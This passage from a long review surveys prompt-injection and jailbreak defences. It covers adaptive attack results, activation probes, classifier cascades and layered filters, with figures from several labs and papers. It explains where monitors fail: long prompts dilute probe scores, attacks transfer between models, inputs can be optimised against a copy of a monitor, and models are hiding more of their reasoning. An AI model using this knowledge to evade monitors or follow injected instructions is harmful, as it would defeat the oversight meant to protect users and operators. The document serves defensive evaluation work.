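Zhang and colleagues also retrained a filter called WARD on their attack pages. Attack success fell from 87.0% to zero on the first agent and from 91.5% to zero on the second. But false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 76.7% and 38.9%, so the filter had largely learned to flag pop-ups in general. The starting success rates are for the fixed pages, and an attacker who adapted to the retrained filter might do better. Both agents ran on a small model with 8 billion parameters, and a larger model might perform better.

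Designers of new defences have begun to run their own adaptive tests. *MINE* (2026) proposes an input modification that deletes suspicious passages from a document. In the paper's test, an adaptive attacker who knew the algorithm and all its settings succeeded 4.76% of the time on short documents and 23.20% on long ones. These results are good, but they come from a single attack design.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tests a trained defence against six adaptive attacks, including methods based on genetic search and reinforcement learning, but runs them on only 40 cases. Even if an attack failed on all 40, its true success rate could be as high as 7% at the 95% confidence level.

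### Stronger attackers

The best evidence on current models comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). Each attack used 16 copies of a language model, working in eight teams of two. The copies shared notes and could see each other's best attempts, and together they had 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios. The attack succeeded if the defending model made a specific tool call unrelated to the user's request.

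Each figure below is the share of scenarios in which the defending model resisted every attempt. Kurakin and colleagues turned off the outside defences that normally protect the Gemini models.

| Defending model | Attacker Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 tries | Attacker Gemini 4 Argon, 150 tries | Attacker Gemini 4 Argon, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
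| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Robustness has improved greatly from one Gemini model to the next, while the three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have hardly any. But a model's score depends heavily on the attacker. Gemini 4 Argon appeared perfectly robust against weaker attackers but failed in a third of the scenarios when the attacker was as capable as itself. A developer who tested it only with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker would have wrongly concluded that it was secure.

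Most of the target actions in these scenarios were harmless, such as logging a blood pressure reading. Kurakin and colleagues chose them to test a model's ability to ignore injected instructions separately from its ability to recognise harm. The model might therefore resist more often if the injected instruction were plainly dangerous. But an attacker can sometimes achieve a harmful result through harmless-looking steps.

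### What the laboratories report

In a public competition whose results came out in March 2026, 464 people tested 13 leading models with more than 272,000 attempts to hijack an agent without the user noticing. Every model failed at least some of the time (Dziemian, 2026). Kurakin and colleagues report that by the autumn, recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude failed on less than 1% of attacks carried over from that competition. The 34% for Gemini 4 Argon came from an attacker that adapted to it, which shows that a model can have a low failure rate on static attacks like these and still be vulnerable to adaptive ones.

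Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed figures for its Claude models. According to VentureBeat, in the February 2026 system card a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time in one setting without additional safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the rate would have passed 99% after 24 attempts. Some scenarios must therefore be much harder to attack than others, and neither the single-attempt rate nor the 200-attempt rate can be calculated from the other.

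Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, states that the model did about as well as Claude Opus 5 or better on every reported prompt-injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic also reported that another model, Mythos 5, had the best result up to then on an outside benchmark by Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition.

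TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's August 2026 figures for GPT-5.6. Sol, one of three versions, failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. Indirect attacks, hidden in material that the agent reads, succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. OpenAI measured these rates per attempt in its own test environments. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red in training its defences, so a different attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red misses.

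Such numbers are a poor basis for ranking the companies because they measure different things. VentureBeat gives the example of a 31.5% attack success rate for an Anthropic model and a robustness score of 0.963 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The first is a rate per attempt in 129 browser environments, against an attacker that adapted as it went. The second covers known attacks on one kind of system. Comparing a company's models on the same test is more informative. GPT-5.4 had scored 0.998, so the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7% with GPT-5.5.

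### The case for raising the attacker's cost

Google responds to results like these by arguing that a defence doesn't have to stop every attack to be useful. In a post on Gemini's layered protection, it argues that its approach forces attackers to use methods that take more resources or are easier to spot. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, as they consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers but not as protection against determined ones.

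Adversarial training seems to make language models harder to attack. SecurityWeek describes a test by Google DeepMind with TAP, an automated attack that retains promising prompt injections and discards the rest. In an email scenario, its success rate fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained on such attacks. Simple add-on defences did less well. SecurityBrief reports that, in the same research, they worked against basic attacks but were less successful against adaptive ones.

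The figures for Gemini 4 Argon also support the argument. An attacker with 150 tries succeeded in 13% of scenarios, and one with 320 tries in 34%. Someone who has to plant each attempt in a real email or web page, and may never learn whether it worked, would get far fewer tries. Repeated failures may also lead the operator to the attacker's account.

The argument is weaker where attackers can develop their attacks on another model. Zhang and colleagues optimised pages against one model and used them unchanged on agents running two others, with average success rates between 84% and 95%. An attacker can therefore search for an attack once, in private, and reuse it against many victims.

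Attacks also become easier as attackers improve. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attacks in 73% of scenarios when the attacker was a copy of itself, but in only 34% when the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon. Both attackers started with a fixed list of strategies. Resistance fell to 5% when Kurakin and colleagues instead had Gemini 4 Argon build its own list from scratch, carrying successful strategies from one scenario to the next.

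## How well do activation monitors protect language models?

A content filter examines only the text of a prompt or response. The language model computes thousands of activations for every token, and these may reveal a harmful request even when its wording looks innocent. Activation monitors usually classify these activations with a linear probe, a simple classifier with one weight for each activation.

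### Building a probe

The developer collects exchanges, each consisting of a user's prompt and the model's response, and labels them harmful or harmless. The model processes each exchange, and the developer records its activations hₜ at every token t. The probe then gives each token a score:

sₜ = w · hₜ + b

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts only w and b, so that harmful exchanges score high and harmless ones low. The language model stays as it was. For a text of n tokens, the simplest probes take the average,

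s(x) = (1/n) · Σₜ sₜ

and convert it to a number between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^(−s(x))). The system flags the text if this number exceeds a threshold, which the developer sets by checking how many harmless texts it would flag.

Suppose each token has only two activations, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. Four tokens with activations (0.5, 1), (1.5, 0.5), (3, 0.5) and (2, 1) get scores of −1, 1.5, 4.5 and 2. The average is 1.75, which converts to 0.85, so a threshold of 0.8 would flag the text. A probe that used the highest token score instead of the average would convert 4.5 to 0.99.

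A monitor that can stop a response partway through has to judge it before it is complete, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful answer may open with a harmless introduction, so training the probe to score every token in it as harmful would teach it to flag harmless openings. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, avoid this by weighting each token's error in proportion to e^(sₜ), where sₜ is the token's score. If three tokens score −3, −2 and 4, their weights are 0.1%, 0.2% and 99.7%, so training hardly affects the first two scores. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm. They also average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd token cannot raise an alarm.

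The probe takes little compute to run because the model computes its activations anyway. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. However, the probe's weights only work with one model's activations, so each new model needs a new probe.

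### Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues work at Anthropic, and their system is meant to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its response. If the score passes a threshold, a text classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two results:

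final score = 0.55 · (probe score) + 0.45 · (classifier score)

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on live traffic without letting it refuse any queries. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the text classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Some of those may have been real attacks, so the false positive rate is at most 0.05%. The system added 3.5% as much computation as Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers did.

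Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack the system, with rewards of up to $35,000. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The table compares the probe system with three earlier systems that used only text classifiers.

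| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

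Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the probe system. The one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

The probe system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities found, but one vulnerability is too few to show that it is the most robust. If it were as vulnerable as the system with two text classifiers, testers would find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts nearly half the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, this would happen about 12% of the time. The protected models, some of the questions and the payment rules also changed between tests. It is safer to conclude that replacing the first text classifier with a probe saved a great deal of computation without any visible loss of robustness.

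Paid attackers can also miss jailbreaks. They found no universal jailbreak for the system with two text classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October 2026 the company had built an automated attacker meant to find jailbreaks of its classifiers at least as well as all its paid participants combined. A test that relied only on people, as this one did, is therefore no longer the hardest available.

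### Google's probes and the problem of long prompts

Google DeepMind's probes are meant to detect attempts to use Gemini for hacking. These are hard to identify because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested many probe designs on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes check prompts but not responses.

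They compared these probes with Gemini models that read the same prompts as text and were instructed to identify misuse. The table shows three of the probes and two of the text classifiers. One linear probe averages the token scores. Another keeps a running average that gives recent tokens the most weight, and uses its highest value. The window probe passes the activations through a small neural network, then takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

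| | Linear probe, average | Linear probe, highest running average | Window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, text | Gemini 2.5 Flash, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.05% | 1.01% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Legitimate security questions | 11.41% | 16.78% | 6.71% | 25.50% | 14.09% |
| Very long coding prompts | 0.5% | 13.55% | 1.23% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
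| **Attacks missed** | | | | | |
| Short requests | 13.69% | 11.37% | 8.58% | 11.37% | 8.58% |
| Requests in very long prompts | 99.13% | 1.73% | 3.03% | 55.41% | 6.06% |
| Conversations that turn harmful | 63.32% | 5.41% | 26.25% | 27.41% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.95% | 2.41% | 10.64% | 8.74% |
| Requests disguised as stories | 47.56% | 14.15% | 42.46% | 41.76% | 20.65% |

The averaging probe misses nearly every attack in a long prompt because the harmless text dilutes the score. For example, 20 harmful tokens that score 3 each average 3 on their own, but in a prompt with 9,980 harmless tokens that score −1 each, the average falls to −0.99. The long prompts in these tests were far longer. Most were copies of software projects with a request inserted, and the harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens. An attacker could evade the probe this way without knowing it existed,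 and an ordinary programmer who pastes in a whole project creates the same conditions.

Taking the highest score avoids dilution but makes false alarms more likely. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold by chance, a prompt of a million harmless tokens has a 63% chance of raising an alarm. The running average reduces this effect, but the probe using it still flagged 13.55% of harmless long prompts and three-quarters of the harmless conversations about security. The window probe, whose alarm depends on ten tokens together, flagged only 1.23% of the harmless long prompts and about 11% of the harmless conversations, but it missed slightly more of the attacks in long prompts.

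Another remedy is to train on long prompts. A probe that learned which tokens to give most weight missed 88% of attacks in long prompts when trained only on short prompts, but only 1.3% when trained on both. Adding long prompts made training 22 times as expensive because their activations do not fit in the chips' memory. The window probe missed only 3% after training on short prompts alone.

Like long prompts, attacks that develop over several turns cause trouble. The window probe missed a quarter of them, even though it was trained on such conversations. Cunningham and colleagues cut every exchange to 20,000 tokens when they compared their probe with text classifiers, so the comparison doesn't show how well the probe handles much longer exchanges.

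Google has deployed probes of this kind in Gemini products but has not published their detection or false positive rates in use. On the test data, the window probe flagged about one in 140 ordinary coding requests. That would mean a lot of refusals if every flag blocked a request, but it is less of a problem if a flag only triggers a second check.

### Detecting injected instructions

Prompt injection calls for a different kind of probe, because the injected instruction may be harmless in itself. The fault is that it came from a web page or an email instead of the user. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, built a detector called TaskTracker that compares the model's activations before and after it reads outside text:

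Δ = h(request + outside text) − h(request)

Here h is the list of activations at the last token. Suppose a user asks the model to summarise an outside text. An ordinary article doesn't change the model's task, but if the article contains an instruction of its own, the activations tend to move in a direction that a linear probe can learn. The method assumes that the user is honest and that the attacker controls only the outside text.

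Abdelnabi and colleagues trained the probe on harmless injected tasks, such as trivia questions, then tested it on jailbreaks and malicious instructions. They compared it with two text classifiers, Prompt Shields and PromptGuard. Each figure below is an AUROC, where guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | First test set | Harder test set |
|---|---|---|
| TaskTracker | 99.6% | 93.4% |
| TaskTracker, retrained on similar data | – | 98.9% |
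| Prompt Shields | 98.8% | 95.9% |
| PromptGuard | 97.4% | 72.8% |

The harder set had about 13,000 examples, including documents of more than 10,000 tokens, other languages, code, encoded text and tool output. On this unfamiliar material, TaskTracker performed worse than Prompt Shields, whose developers had trained it on similar data, but it outperformed Prompt Shields after equivalent training. The comparison therefore reflects differences in training data as much as the value of activations. It also omits the detection rate at an acceptable false positive rate, which is the figure an operator most needs.

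Another test gives better evidence that activations carry useful information. Abdelnabi and colleagues took questions they had injected as instructions and worked them into clean articles as ordinary prose. A probe on late layers scored about 99% at telling the two uses apart, while a probe on early layers scored around 60%, not far above guessing. The late activations evidently reflect whether the model treats a question as addressed to it.

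In its original form, TaskTracker takes somewhat more computation than an ordinary probe because the model must also process an added prompt to list the requests it is about to carry out. Abdelnabi and colleagues later found that this prompt may not be necessary.

### Are probes harder to bypass than text filters?

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, recommend activation monitors as one layer of a defence. They argue that these monitors can often be harder to bypass than text-only filters because they depend on the model's own understanding of what it is writing. For example, if an attacker gets a model to describe a dangerous synthesis in cooking terms, a filter that checks only the response has just the recipe to go on. But the model must keep track of the real chemicals to give useful instructions, and a probe may be able to detect that.

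Disguises like this can also make the answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer, Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and 49% with the other. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this drop in quality disappears as models become more capable, so defenders can't rely on it.

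The leaderboard does not measure whether probes are harder to bypass. Timm and colleagues ran 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques against commercial models. They found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These results do not isolate the effect of any one safeguard, and the tests left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. Timm and colleagues cite Cunningham and colleagues for the recommendation.

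Cunningham and colleagues compared probes and text classifiers on the same data, about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to jailbreak Claude. They set every detector to flag 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the best probe, which did better than the smaller of two text classifiers and slightly worse than the larger. On its own, then, the probe was no harder to bypass than a good text classifier. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests.

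Combining the probe with the larger text classifier worked better than using either alone or combining the two text classifiers. The larger classifier's scores also agreed less with the probe's than with the smaller text classifier's. An attacker may therefore find it harder to fool a probe and a text filter together than two text filters, which is a narrower claim than the one in the leaderboard report. The test used a fixed collection of attacks, so it doesn't measure how hard it would be to find new ones against the probe.

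In Google's tests, how well activation monitors work seems to depend on how the attack is disguised. On published jailbreaks, such as adding a suffix to the request, the window probe missed 2.4% of attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7% when reading the text. When requests were disguised as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash 21%. The probe's activations also came from Flash, which could recognise many of these stories as attacks when told to look for them. The probe could not find the same information in Flash's activations during normal use, so a probe does not automatically benefit from everything the model can understand.

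Probes may have their clearest advantage against attacks that use ciphers. Kramár and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jack Youstra and colleagues in which probes defended against these attacks better than language-model classifiers did.

### What the attacker can see

When a company keeps a model's weights private, outsiders can see neither the activations nor the probe. Anthropic's paid attackers spent 1,736 hours working under these conditions, so their results apply only to black-box attacks. They provide no evidence about attacks by someone who has stolen the weights or works inside the company.

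Open weights remove most of the secrecy around a monitor, because anyone can run the model, record its activations and train a probe on similar examples. Secrecy gave little protection in Carlini and Wagner's experiments on images, where most attacks built against a substitute detector also evaded the real one. Inputs optimised against a probe can evade it too, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

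The consequences depend on who runs the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model to get help with a weapon can leave the probe out. Timm and colleagues point out that such a person can manipulate how the model runs, whereas a company that hosts a model can add defences around it. In prompt injection, the victim runs the model and the attacker supplies only a web page or an email, so the probe stays in place. However, the attacker can study a copy of the model in private beforehand.

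Abdelnabi and colleagues published their probes for six open-weight models, so an attacker could study the detectors as well as the models. An operator could train a private replacement with far less data, since 5% of the original training data, or about 40,000 examples, gave nearly the same performance. However, a new probe trained on similar data may have much the same weaknesses.

### Translating activations into text

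A linear probe tests for one property that its developer chose in advance. Anthropic also uses tools that translate a model's activations into text, which can reveal problems nobody thought to train a probe for. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that such tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The team is mainly concerned with misconduct by the model, whether or not an attacker caused it.

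The need for these monitors is growing because newer models write down less of their reasoning. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Activations are still available when the text reveals nothing, but they are still hard to interpret, and Anthropic's team does not yet consider its monitors reliable enough to be a primary defence.

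## What do the defences cost, and does combining them help?

No defence described so far stops every attacker, so many operators run several at once. Each one has a cost.

The table compares these costs. Its example of activation monitoring is the Iris Cyber Probe, which monitors Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. Alfano, Stein and colleagues built the probe to detect requests for help with hacking (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). The figures come from different tasks, so they are better evidence of the kind of cost to expect than of its size.

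| Defence | Extra training | Extra work per input | Clean accuracy lost | Legitimate inputs flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | At least doubles the computation | None | 3.5 to 17.5 points on average, depending on the dataset and budget | None | Xu and colleagues, Bunzel |
| Input modification (simple filters, CIFAR-10) | None | One quick transformation | 0.3 points for five-bit rounding, 5.6 for a median filter | None | Xu and colleagues |
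| Output-based detection (feature squeezing) | None | Two or three more runs of the model | None on accepted images | 4.9% on CIFAR-10, 8.3% on ImageNet | Xu and colleagues |
| Activation monitoring (Iris Cyber Probe) | A small probe, trained on about a million labelled passages | No extra run of the model, but 0.6% to 4.8% less output per second | None | 5.4% of harmless test sessions, 0.6% of ordinary coding sessions | Alfano and colleagues |
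| Content filter (Anthropic's first text classifiers) | Fine-tuning of separate models | 23% more computation | None | 0.38% of real queries | Cunningham and colleagues |

Some of these defences can take much more computation. In adversarial training, each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, and developers commonly use ten attack steps for every update. Randomised smoothing, a form of input modification, can take 100,000 runs of the network to certify one image.

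The probe reduced output by as little as 0.6%, but this required an extra graphics processor alongside the four running the model, so output per processor fell by about 20%. When the probe shared the original four processors, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

Adversarial training can cause more errors on clean images than a detector causes false alarms. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained models are on average 7.6 points less accurate than comparable undefended ones, or 76,000 more wrong labels per million images. A detector with a 5% false positive rate would wrongly reject about 50,000 of the same million. The operator can review the rejected images but doesn't know which labels are wrong.

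### When attacks are rare

Suppose 100 of a million inputs are attacks, and a detector has an 85% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate, much like feature squeezing on CIFAR-10. It flags 85 attacks and about 50,000 legitimate inputs, so about one alarm in 589 is real. If a reviewer spends one minute on each alarm, checking them all takes more than 800 hours. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% at the same detection rate would leave about 1,000 false alarms, and about one alarm in 13 would be real.

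That calculation keeps the detection rate at 85%, but a stricter threshold usually lowers it. At a false positive rate of 1.28%, feature squeezing detected only 62% of attacks on CIFAR-10. On the same million inputs, there would be 62 real alarms and about 12,800 false ones.

False alarms also accumulate when a monitor checks an agent repeatedly during one task. If each check has an independent chance p of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in n checks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates that a 5% rate per check gives a 40.1% chance of at least one false alarm over ten checks and 64.2% over twenty. Keeping the chance over ten checks at 5% would require a rate of about 0.5% per check.

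A probe can score well overall and still fail as an alarm. Gao tested one on an agent that had just read an injected instruction, with ten attempts at each task. The probe ranked a successful attack above a harmless attempt about 92% of the time. But at a threshold meant to raise false alarms on at most 5% of tasks, it detected none of the 38 tasks that included a successful attack. Two other monitors, set for a 10% false alarm rate, had actual rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. These results are tentative because the test had slightly fewer successful attacks than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance.

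Setting a reliable threshold takes data too. By Gao's formula, an operator needs at least 59 independent legitimate cases to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is no more than 5%, and at least 2,995 to be equally confident that it is no more than 0.1%.

The cases also have to resemble the traffic the monitor will check. At the same setting, the Iris Cyber Probe flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions but 5.73% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. A company whose customers do security work could therefore have about ten times as many false alarms as one with ordinary programmers.

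### A filter in front of a trained network

Xu and colleagues tested whether input modification and adversarial training work better together. They attacked all 10,000 MNIST test digits with PGD, allowing changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. With one-bit rounding alone, accuracy was 87.60%. A network adversarially trained with PGD scored 14.84% without rounding and 94.21% with it.

The trained network did badly alone against the 0.4 attack because its developers had trained it only against changes of up to 0.3. At 0.2 and 0.3, it did better than the filter. The combination worked at 0.4 because rounding removed most of the attack before the image reached the network. Only the grey pixels, mostly at the edges of pen strokes, could flip. The network then had to classify a digit with a few wrong pixels.

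The attacker did not know about the filter. An attacker who did could choose which grey pixels to flip and avoid changes that rounding would undo. This attacker would still be limited on MNIST, since a change of 0.4 cannot turn a fully black pixel white. The combination may therefore be fairly robust on these digits, but Xu and colleagues did not test it against such an attacker. The result is a poor guide to photographs, where rounding removes much less of an attack.

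### When two layers multiply protection

Suppose an operator has two detectors, each with an 85% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate, and their errors are independent. Each misses 15% of attacks, so 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of attacks get past both. The operator can reject an input when either detector flags it, or only when both do. The table shows the results for a million inputs that include 100 attacks.

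| Rule | Detection rate | False positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 85% | 5% | 85 | 49,995 |
| Either of two | 97.75% | 9.75% | 98 | 97,490 |
| Both of two | 72.25% | 0.25% | 72 | 2,500 |

Adding a second detector therefore improves one rate at the expense of the other, even under ideal conditions.

If two detectors are independent, an attack that evades the first is no more likely than any other to evade the second. Attacks that transfer between detectors violate this independence. If 60% of the attacks that evade the first detector also evade the second, the pair misses 0.15 × 0.6 = 9% of attacks instead of 2.25%. If all of them do, the second detector adds no protection.

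An adaptive attacker can search for an input that evades both detectors, as He and colleagues did with three joined detectors, instead of relying on chance transfer. One such input may be enough. The 2.25% figure comes from attacks made without regard to the detectors, so it is little guide to how hard that search would be.

### Layers around an open-weight model

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, measured how much each layer added on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their defence has two stages:

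1. The system marks the user's message as data, as in Spotlighting, and adds a reminder of the model's safety obligations.
2. After the model responds, the same model reads the response without the conversation and judges whether it is harmful. If so, the system sends a refusal instead.

The evaluation used 300 harmful requests, first with one fixed prompt for each, then with another language model that could revise its prompt up to ten times. It also measured how often the defended models refused 250 harmless prompts written to look harmful.

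| Defence | Qwen, fixed prompt | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed prompt | Llama, ten attempts | Harmless prompts refused, Qwen | Harmless prompts refused, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% | 9.6% | 8.0% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% | 10.8% | 22.8% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% | 12.4% | 13.6% |
| Both stages | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% | 19.6% | 25.6% |

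Combining the two input defences helped little. Together they cut the success rate of fixed prompts on Qwen to 18.3%, only two percentage points lower than Spotlighting alone. If each had independently blocked its usual share of attacks, the rate would have fallen to about 14%. Checking the response as well cut the rate from 18.3% to 9.7%.

The input defences also failed on many of the same requests. Of the requests where the adaptive attacker beat Spotlighting on Qwen, 73% also got past the reminder in a separate attack. The reminder failed on 60% of all requests, so the overlap would have been about 60% if the failures were independent. Both defences depend on the model following an added instruction, which may explain the extra overlap. The response check instead depends on the model recognising its own harmful output.

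Most of the extra refusals came from the input stage. The response check caused only 16 of the 49 wrongful refusals on Qwen and four of the 64 on Llama. The check adds one pass through the model, which produces a single word. Using it alone might therefore be a better trade-off, but Bayoumi and colleagues did not test that. On Llama, the full defence's advantage over the reminder alone was small enough to be due to chance.

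An earlier version of the defence used a classifier to decide which prompts needed protection. It labelled 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe and passed them to the model undefended. Those requests accounted for 73% of all successful attacks, so Bayoumi and colleagues removed the classifier.

Hiding the model's replies from the attacker made little difference. In a test of 100 requests on Qwen, the attacker beat the full defence on 48 when it could read the replies and on 41 when it could not. Most of the attacker's advantage came from having more attempts, so limiting repeated attempts might help more than making refusals less informative.

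### Which attacker each layer is meant to stop

The AI Security Leaderboard report by Timm and colleagues proposes, as a minimum standard for commercial models, that no known or easily found combination of common jailbreak techniques should reliably get usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The first version covers 67 techniques, which an attacker can combine in more than 100 million ways. It excludes attacks that adapt to the target's responses, so a model could meet the standard and still be vulnerable to them.

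The standard is aimed at attackers with little money or skill. Timm and colleagues estimated that finding a universal jailbreak by random search costs an average of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These estimates assume that the attacker has the researchers' software.

The standard does not require particular defences, but the report recommends several layers. They are meant to stop different attackers:

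| Layer | Attacker it is meant to stop | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to put the developer's instructions first | A user who tells the model to drop its rules or adopt a new role | A prompt revised until the model gives way |
| Input filter | Someone who asks openly or reuses a known jailbreak | A disguised request, or one spread over several messages |
| Output filter | Someone whose innocent-looking prompt produces plainly harmful text | An answer in code or metaphor |
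| Monitor of the model's written reasoning | Someone who has the model encode or translate its final answer | Harmful steps that the model does not write down |
| Activation monitor | Someone who disguises the text but still needs the model to work out the harmful content | An input optimised against the monitor or a copy of it |

Timm and colleagues recommend that filters read the whole conversation and decode common ciphers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out every layer in the table except the training.

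### Cheap monitors that call costly ones

In a cascade, a monitor that uses little compute checks everything and sends suspicious cases to a more accurate monitor that uses more. The first monitor's false alarms are tolerable, even in large numbers, because each one only triggers another check. In Anthropic's trial, described earlier, a million queries would lead to about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals.

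Cunningham and colleagues compared the extra computation that four systems required, taking the older pair of prompt and response classifiers as 100%. One larger classifier reading every exchange required 150%. Putting a smaller text classifier in front of a newer large one reduced this to 27.8%, partly through other efficiency improvements. The smaller classifier used about a third as much computation per exchange as the large one, but it read all the traffic and accounted for 77% of the system's total. Replacing it with a probe reduced the total to 3.5%.

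In Google's cascade, the probe clears prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues found that sending about 8% of prompts to Flash produced a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Their error measure weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A cascade costing about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone also had a lower error than Flash, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash increased the error.

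Both cascades have the weakness that Bayoumi and colleagues found in their classifier. If the first monitor rates an attack as clearly harmless, the second, which uses more compute, never checks it.

A more accurate first monitor reduces this risk. The Iris Cyber Probe keeps a running summary of the conversation, and its developers trained it on labels for individual passages. It detected 93.1% of harmful passages in long agent sessions, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3 reading the text, with both set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set. The comparison favours the probe because it specialises in hacking, while Kimi K3 is a general-purpose model. On single requests, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe when false alarms had to be rare.

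Alfano and colleagues also tested the probe as a second layer behind Beam's own safeguards. They replayed attacks by Gray Swan's automated agent, which had adapted to Beam but received no feedback from the probe. When flagged attacks were counted as blocked, the success rate fell from 8.27% of attempts to 0.56%. The number of harmful goals for which at least one attack worked fell less sharply, from 77 to 16 out of 88.
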